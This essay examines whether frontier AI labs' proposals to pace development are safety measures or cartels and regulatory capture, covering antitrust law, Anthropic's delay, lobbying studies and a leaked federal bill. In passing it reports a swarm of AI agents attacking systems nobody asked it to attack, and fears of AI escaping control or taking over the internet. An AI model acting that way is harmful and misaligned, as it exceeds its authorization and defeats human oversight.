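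Suppose, with invented numbers, that two leading companies each spend $5 billion on a new model every six months. Neither will stop alone, because its customers would leave for the other. If they agree to release a new model every nine months instead, each spends $6.7 billion a year rather than $10 billion and loses no customers to the other. Each would save this $3.3 billion a year even if the models were harmless, while customers would wait three months longer for every improvement.

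Nicholas Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are the classic example. A formal agreement to pause AI development might well count as one. The companies could then owe three times the damage they had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

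A court that did consider the justification might still reject it. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy behind antitrust law, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead suggests that courts might be kinder to AI companies because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them, though a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

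### Why one careful company may not be enough

A company that slows down alone loses customers, and the danger remains if a competitor builds the same model a few months later. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, probably because none could be sure the others would.

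This is a problem of external costs, since the cautious company pays for its caution while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. If every company would prefer a safer pace but none will go first, an agreement to slow down could leave the public better off, even though it would also save the companies money.

A safety pact needs much the same mechanisms as a cartel. Each member has to promise to hold back, prove that it has done so, and face some penalty for cheating. As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause work would also prove an agreement between competitors.

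The conditions that start and end a slowdown are better evidence of whether it is a safety measure or a cartel. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models, and they all resume once the models meet set safety thresholds. A cartel would have no reason to tie its restrictions to failed tests, except as a disguise. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another.

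### What the employees and Amodei proposed

Felstead reports that by late June 2026 Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,171. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask it to slow anything down yet.

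The signers included senior figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. His signature is weak evidence against the cartel theory, because his company is a start-up and a cartel of leading companies might well hurt it.

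In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

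Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away. Some useful forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

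He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That argument is a sensible way to persuade competitors to join, but an antitrust lawyer could quote it against him, because a cartel also lets its members compete less hard without losing business to each other.

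In late November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself and pace the frontier more generally. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this general pacing meant blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still thought pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

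Under the speed limit described in Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), a developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The limit need not stop the developer from selling the new model in the meantime, whereas an ordinary cartel takes goods off the market. Customers would still get the next model later, however.

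### A six-month lead

Whether a compulsory wait helps or hurts the leading company depends on who else has to wait and for how long. Suppose the leader has just finished a model, and a follower will finish an equally good one in six months. Each company uses its newest model to help build the next one, and each build takes six months. A rule now requires a three-month wait before a new model may be used to help build its successor. The table shows the month in which each company would finish each successor, with the leader's month listed first.

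| | No rule | Only the leader waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 6 and 12 | 9 and 12 | 9 and 15 |
| Second successor | 12 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 18 and 24 |
| Third successor | 18 and 24 | 27 and 24 | 27 and 33 |

If the follower is exempt from the wait, the lead shrinks from six months to three with the first successor and disappears with the second. By the third, the follower is three months ahead. If both companies wait, the lead stays at six months and the leader spends less each year on new models, as in the cartel example. A leader that cared only about profit would therefore want everyone to wait.

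But exempting the follower does much less for safety. The third successor, which would arrive in month 18 without a rule, arrives in month 24 if the follower is exempt. Every later model is also six months late, because the follower now reaches each one first. A company that slows down alone can't delay the danger by more than its initial lead. If both companies wait, the third successor is nine months late, and the delay grows with each new model.

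A rule could also apply only to whichever company has the most capable model. The follower would then catch up in month 18, after which both companies would have to wait, and the third successor would arrive in month 27. The public would get the same delay as if both had waited from the start, but the leader would lose its lead. Amodei said in August that Anthropic's proposals try to slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and this rule would do that. A leader that supported this version would be hard to accuse of protecting itself. The leader could fairly object, though, that companies level with each other may race harder and that the one catching up may be less careful.

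The length of the wait matters as much as the exemption. If the follower is exempt, a 60-day wait per generation of models would use up a six-month lead in about three generations, while a 14-day wait would take about thirteen. A short wait therefore helps challengers little, even if they are exempt from it.

American law also can't make Chinese developers wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Three-month waits would use up that lead in two to four generations. Amodei's September plan therefore included talks with China and continued export controls, which would slow foreign developers without their agreement.

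Besides relying on their own models, real followers can learn from a leader's published research or train on its model's outputs, and a wait gives them more time to do both. The lead could therefore shrink somewhat even if everyone waited.

### Who asked for an antitrust exemption

The employees' statement asked for no relief from antitrust law. Others asked for exemptions of very different sizes.

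The smallest exemption was in a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a narrow exemption for AI labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports another attempt to get an exemption through Congress. In March, Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that lawmakers could copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity.

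In September, Amodei went further and asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety matters. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that governments would only have to permit these talks, not take part in them. An American waiver would not bind European authorities, and the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. That seems harsh, because we should want companies to ask whether something is legal before they do it. The companies' decision to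 go ahead before they had an answer is more awkward for them.

The largest request was for a broad exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about it. This exemption could cover the agreement in the cartel example, in which each company saved $3.3 billion a year. A narrow exemption for sharing warnings about hackers would not bring companies those savings, so a critic can oppose the broad exemption without opposing the narrow one.

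Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different way to structure safety talks. Suspicion is reasonable because companies can already do a lot of safety work together legally, and a government can order a slowdown itself if one is necessary. A broad exemption would mainly let companies settle the terms in private, where they could choose a pace that suited them and call it safe.

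The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views in November and found almost no support for Congress to create a special antitrust exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries justifying anticompetitive standards as safety measures. But many of the experts wanted the antitrust agencies to give guidance, such as telling companies in advance whether they would object to a particular plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law gives companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

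In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that the mere risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing, but he doesn't want a general exemption. In his 2026 article, he calls a law that requires developers to stop at set levels of capability the "cleanest solution", because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

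According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson sees a contradiction in companies asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, and he doubts their sincerity. A company could honestly want both, since Congress might take years to pass a law and an agreement could fill the gap. But the two requests differ in commercial value, because Congress decides how long a slowdown lasts and who is exempt under a law, while the companies decide under a private agreement. An antitrust exemption that expired as soon as a law took effect, and that required companies to publish whatever they agreed, would address much of Ferguson's concern.

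### Permission, policing and short waits

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, said that companies don't need permission to slow down. He is right about the law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, not to a company's own decision to delay its model. His point applies most strongly to a leading company, which can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. If Amodei really believes that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet, we can fairly ask why he would base his schedule on a competitor's.

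Companies can also influence each other without making a deal. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. It worked quickly in September, when Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. This supports Sacks, since neither company had a waiver. But the plaintiffs in the antitrust case cite the same public exchange as evidence of an agreement, so even copying a competitor's safety practice may carry some legal risk.

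Sacks's argument is weaker for burdensome measures than for light ones. A company can host a few evaluators without falling behind, but a year's delay would lose it far more than a six-month lead. As the example shows, the delay would also postpone the danger by only six months. Coordination may therefore still be necessary, even though each company is free to slow down alone.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is a different charge from his first one. The plan asks for compulsory rules, so the companies would not be slowing down by private agreement, but the rules might still suit them. That would depend mainly on whether followers had to wait too.

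Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares much of Amodei's worry and objects to his role. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks that an unrestrained race for customers and investors is a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of his argument, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he writes that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market.)

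Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf's best point is that bankers take those supervisors seriously because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation can embarrass the company but can't fine it or stop a training run.

The November outline partly meets this objection, because it would make outside testing mandatory and let the authorities block a model. Amodei had also asked governments in September to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators. But Karpf's criticism still applies to everything Anthropic does voluntarily, since the company can change its mind without breaking any law.

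Someone who fears AI as much as Amodei does could also object that his waits are too short. He hoped to gain a year or two, but gaining even one year would take about four generations of models with 90-day waits, or about six with 60-day waits. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, so a 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling period. If a company would have spent two months testing a new model before relying on it anyway, a 60-day wait would add no delay.

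A required 90-day wait after each model matters more as AI development speeds up. If a company needs six months to build a model, the wait makes each generation take about 50% longer. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. However fast research becomes, the company can produce only about four generations a year. The wait would do much less about models that are already dangerous, and a power to block them would be more useful.

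### What slowing down cost Anthropic

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

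Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day wait between training a new model and using it to develop the next generation. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

These steps are evidence about Anthropic's motives only if a company that didn't care about safety would have found them too expensive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay could halve its lead. That is a considerable sacrifice in a business where customers can switch to a better model.

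Other facts make the delay look cheaper. Anthropic's existing models remained on sale, so it lost no immediate revenue, and AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) notes that smaller internal research continued. Some of the work would have been worth paying for anyway, because protecting the weights stops competitors from stealing Anthropic's most valuable property, and customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Outsiders also can't check whether the company would have been ready to start training in November.

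Moving the staff probably cost little in salaries. At $1 million a year each, 100 employees would cost $100 million a year, while the share sale brought in $81 billion. But experienced AI researchers are scarce, and the larger loss is the work on new models that these employees are no longer doing. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, also considered the staff moves a significant loss and thought it wrong to treat the announcement as just a delay.

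Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. By then the company had the money from the share sale, so the announcement could not reduce the proceeds. The timing gives some support to Karpf, who had wanted Anthropic to put its concern ahead of the sale. But it also counts against the idea that the delay was a sales pitch to investors, which would have been more useful before they paid.

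The 14-day wait is a weaker sign of sincerity. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days, and a 14-day wait would reduce a six-month lead by only about two weeks per generation. He could reasonably answer that a longer wait makes sense only if competitors observe it too. But a company that wanted to look careful without giving up much would say the same thing, so the gap between 14 days and 60 doesn't show whether his company is sincere.

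Together, the steps are moderately good evidence against the simplest cartel theory. A cartel member holds back because the others have promised to do the same, but Anthropic announced its delay without making it conditional on anyone else's. The steps are much weaker evidence about the law Anthropic wants, because a leading company can sincerely delay six weeks for safety and still prefer a rule that makes its followers wait just as long.

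Anthropic also differs somewhat from the textile mills that defended the cotton dust rule after they had paid for new machines. A mill buys its machines only once, but a company that has waited 14 days, or six weeks, still bears the full cost of the next wait. Anthropic's voluntary steps therefore don't make a compulsory 90-day wait much cheaper for it, which weakens the suspicion that it wants to impose on others a cost it has already paid.

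## What AI companies have lobbied for

Anthropic's six-week delay affected only its own models. Companies lobby to change the rules for everyone, so their lobbying is more relevant to a charge of capture. In most AI lobbying on record, companies have asked for weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that would keep challengers out, though Anthropic's record is mixed.

### What policy experts told researchers

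In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They chose interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public, and kept them anonymous so that people could discuss the policy process in more depth. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. They didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

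Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said AI companies weren't trying to protect their products with regulation because the products weren't yet a commercial success. That reason has weakened since 2024, because the leading companies now have large businesses to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because a competitor already needs "billion-dollar training runs", and this reason still holds.

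A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy. A large company may want the law to require whatever it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. The textile mills were in the same position once they had bought their new machines.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because in early 2024 there was hardly any American AI law to capture. The sample was also small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. Interviews of this kind can show what well-placed people believe about lobbying, but not that lobbying changed a law.

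Wei and colleagues also collected figures on the scale of lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held about AI in 2023 were with industry. These figures show who had access to policymakers but not which policies they sought.

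### Counting tactics and arguments

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger study from June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and ignoring existing laws. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection they had gathered themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

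That total depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles.

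Birhane and colleagues also use the word capture very broadly. Many of their instances are companies breaking or stretching copyright, privacy or labour law. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires policy to have changed, so breaking a law is not in itself capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their figure of 249 is best read as a count of reported tactics.

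About half of the articles contained at least one argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. They sorted these arguments into 11 kinds, all of which favor fewer, later or softer rules. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. Others appealed to national interest, competitiveness or the merits of self-regulation.

If companies had often sought strict rules to burden their rivals, we might expect to see some of their warnings about dangerous AI on the list. But the researchers were mainly concerned about weak oversight, so they may not have counted a request for licensing as a sign of capture. The Reuters articles they used also end in March 2025, before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws.

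### When safety work is itself a form of lobbying

Companies can also influence regulation through the technology they build. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A messaging company can avoid government demands for its users' messages by encrypting them so that it can't read them, which protects users and also saves the company trouble. A company that tests its own models may change future law by persuading lawmakers that compulsory tests are unnecessary.

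In 2023, OpenAI told the federal government that tests of AI risk and capability were still "nascent" and suggested that the government help them mature. In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei argued that the science of testing AI was young, and that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge argue that lawmakers should judge a safety technique partly by its effect on the law. They don't claim that such tests are useless, or show that any legislature dropped a rule because of them. Their argument seems right, but it doesn't settle what motivated the companies. The science of testing really was young in 2024, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have been glad to point this out. Amodei later dropped the argument and asked for compulsory tests, which counts somewhat in his favour, because a company using immaturity only as an excuse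 could have kept using it for years.

### What companies write in public comments

American agencies usually invite public comments before they issue a rule. Some scholars suspect companies of using these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, a tactic called information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664, and then used language models to help identify the sources each comment cited.

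Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers conclude that there is little sign of information capture through comments alone. They add that the pattern fits badly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

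However, citations are a poor measure of how much a company knows. A developer's main advantage is unpublished knowledge of its own models, which it can state without a citation or withhold. Several of the experts in Wei's study complained that companies withheld such information. The business category also includes every company that sent a long enough comment, so its results are weak evidence about the few frontier developers. Because many of the proposals had not yet led to rules, Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment had influenced a rule.

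They found that organisations of all kinds cited their own work, a habit people often associate with industry. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities.

### The European AI Act

The lobbying over Europe's AI Act is the clearest case of companies asking for less regulation. Experts told Wei's team that companies had tried to raise the compute threshold for advanced models, so that fewer would qualify, and to widen the exemption for open-source AI. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, helped the French start-up Mistral by lobbying for a provision that would have exempted it.

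Mistral was a challenger, and a higher threshold would have spared other challengers too, so this lobbying can't have been an attempt by incumbents to shut out small companies. If it was capture, it was the corrosive kind, which weakens regulation.

Google made a more technical argument. According to Yew and Judge, it told European officials that they should encourage privacy-protecting methods, and that developers who used them would find it hard to prove that their data met the Act's standards or to give regulators direct access to it. This difficulty comes partly from the technology. Some of these methods train a model on data that never leaves users' phones, so inspectors have no central collection to examine. Officials needed to know this and to notice that it would also spare Google an inspection.

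In 2022 OpenAI privately sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not by itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had publicly asked the Senate to require licences. Wei and colleagues cite Time's report to support their statement that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

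The two requests could be consistent. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified, and GPT-3 was far weaker than the models he wanted to license. A company could believe that today's model needs light rules and a future one needs strict ones. But the European rule was close to becoming law, while the American licence was only an idea, and a company risks much less by supporting a rule that may never exist.

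Trade associations make such comparisons harder, because a company can praise regulation under its own name while its association lobbies against it. In Wei's study, a congressional staffer said that these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and other experts thought that the largest members had the most control over them.

The lobbying continued after the Act passed. Birhane and colleagues report that officials, working with industry, weakened the code of practice for general-purpose models at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Meta still refused to sign the code in July 2025, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to.

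More recently, the European Commission has proposed to "simplify" its digital laws. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* criticises a change that would let companies use sensitive personal data to train AI if they had appropriate safeguards. It argues that small companies would struggle to document what "appropriate" meant, while dominant ones would in effect have permission to use the data. If this is right, a looser rule can also favour incumbents, because a company with many lawyers can deal with a vague standard more easily.

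### California's two bills

In 2024, SB 1047 became the first serious AI safety bill that American companies could support or oppose. Large parts of the industry opposed it "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the opponents. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead.

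OpenAI asked California not to pass SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and safety protocols on any challenger that trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI wanted regulation as a barrier to entry. The company may have sincerely preferred a federal law, as Altman had told the Senate, or it may have preferred no law, but under either explanation it was not trying to burden its rivals through California.

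Elon Musk supported the bill, although his AI company was then a challenger. The simple theory of entry barriers predicts the reverse, that incumbents would support the bill and challengers would oppose it.

Anthropic took a middle position on SB-1047 and asked for amendments. The main one, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, was for the state to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would hold developers responsible for catastrophes they had caused instead of deciding in advance what precautions they must take. One commenter found this passage particularly concerning.

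The threat of a lawsuit is known to deter a developer less well when the harm could exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of damage. A developer worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat will make it only about as careful as if the damage were $5 billion. A developer worth $200 billion would have to take the whole amount into account. Liability therefore deters the richest companies most. Anthropic's proposal would have weakened the bill for all developers, but most for small ones, so it would have been a poor way to keep them out of the market.

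The legislature accepted much of what Anthropic asked for, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

A year later Anthropic did endorse SB 53. Its stated reasons matched the former staffer's explanation almost exactly. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that all covered models would have to meet the same standard. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, and praised the exemptions for start-ups.

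Anthropic supported SB 53, a law that would require little new work from it. The companies with the most to do would have been other large developers without a published safety framework. If SB 53 was an entry barrier, it was a low one, and it applied to companies that could easily comply. OpenAI asked for something even milder, urging Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code or made a testing agreement with the federal government.

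Anthropic has not supported every state bill from the start. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, complained that some key definitions in New York's RAISE Act were too broad or unclear. Companies could reasonably want clearer definitions, but the changes New York later made under industry pressure also cut the penalties.

### A federal law to replace state laws

Preemption became the main dispute in 2025. In March OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from the hundreds of bills pending in state legislatures. Republicans in Congress soon proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

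Amodei opposed the freeze in a June 2025 New York Times essay, urging lawmakers to write federal transparency rules instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from Trump's budget bill.

A company that wanted only to escape regulation should have welcomed the freeze, so Amodei's opposition is good evidence against the corrosive theory of Anthropic at that time. Opposing the freeze also put the company at odds with a president who could hurt it.

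The next proposals offered something in return for preemption. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also bar states for three years from targeting the development of AI models. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill in Congress.

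Whether such an exchange weakens regulation depends on how the federal law compares with the state laws it replaces. It also depends on whether Congress or an agency can easily strengthen the federal law later, since a company that dislikes regulation would gain most from a modest rule that blocks all future ones.

### Money for elections

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei's experts said many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

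In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It started with more than $100 million in commitments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major backer, in his own name. One of the PAC's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta also set up its own political committees.

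In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The opposing committee had started with about five times that amount.

These donors had different interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it may have feared that regulation would keep them out of the market, or it may have wanted less oversight of all its investments. Brockman's money is easier to interpret because he helps run OpenAI, an incumbent. He probably would not have paid to defeat a politician who wrote safety laws if he had expected such laws to protect OpenAI from competition.

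Anthropic's donation supports more regulation, so it can't be corrosive capture. It fits both a sincere wish for safety and an attempt to obtain rules that burden rivals, and its size doesn't help to distinguish the two. Some well-known donations are even weaker evidence of what the donor wants from AI policy. Birhane and colleagues note that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, but he had many reasons besides AI for wanting Trump to win.

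### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. Four months earlier, the company had published its *Advanced AI Framework*, in which it asked for government power to block dangerous models. We can therefore compare its public proposal with the bill it wrote for lawmakers.

| | Public framework, June | Private draft, October |
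|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency could rate them and assign the best ones at random | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Possibly a common fund | The developer may, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | Several possible routes, through an agency or a court | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

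Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would make developers hire outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008. A ban on tying payment to the result would not remove this incentive, because a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year.

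The draft bill would let the government block a model only under narrow conditions. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

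Stanciuc points out that the numbers in Anthropic's draft match California's. But California uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, which makes its law broad. Anthropic's draft is narrow because it uses them as a threshold that the government must meet before it can act.

The word "imminent" could matter even more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators conclude that a new model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within a few years. The expected loss is 100 lives, twice the draft's figure. A judge could still reasonably decide that an unlikely event that may be years away is not imminent, and the model would stay on sale.

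An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could not order the developer to stop and would have to make its own detailed case to a court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C. would decide. The judge would consider every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but a judge with no training in AI would have to settle a technical dispute.

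The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. This omission may be less serious than it looks, because the department would already have proved a catastrophic risk before the judge weighed these harms. In a close case, though, listing only the harms of blocking the model could sway the judge against a block.

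Preemption drew the strongest criticism. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, but not child-safety laws. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. The draft would also give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

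Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act. It had good provisions on companies' security, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic often talks about these dangers, and a company that only wanted to look responsible might not have addressed them.

### Was the draft a barrier to entry?

In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (roughly, "Behind a secret draft, the AI giants can no longer hide their ambitions"), 陈 (2026) read the draft as protection for incumbents. 陈 argued that companies already at the table could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while latecomers would have to pay an absurdly high price to enter.

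But 陈 also estimated that only five companies would meet the framework's thresholds today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Ordinary start-ups would not need an evaluation, and if Bullock is right that evaluators would compete on price, a well-funded challenger could buy one cheaply. The draft would therefore do little to keep out competitors, for the same reasons that it was weak as a safety law.

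Anthropic's troubles with the government offer a better explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. Export controls then took its newest models offline that summer. The leaked draft would stop any other federal agency or official from suspending a frontier model on its own, which looks like a response to such treatment. Hashim came to the same conclusion, calling the bill the work of a company "focused on protecting itself".

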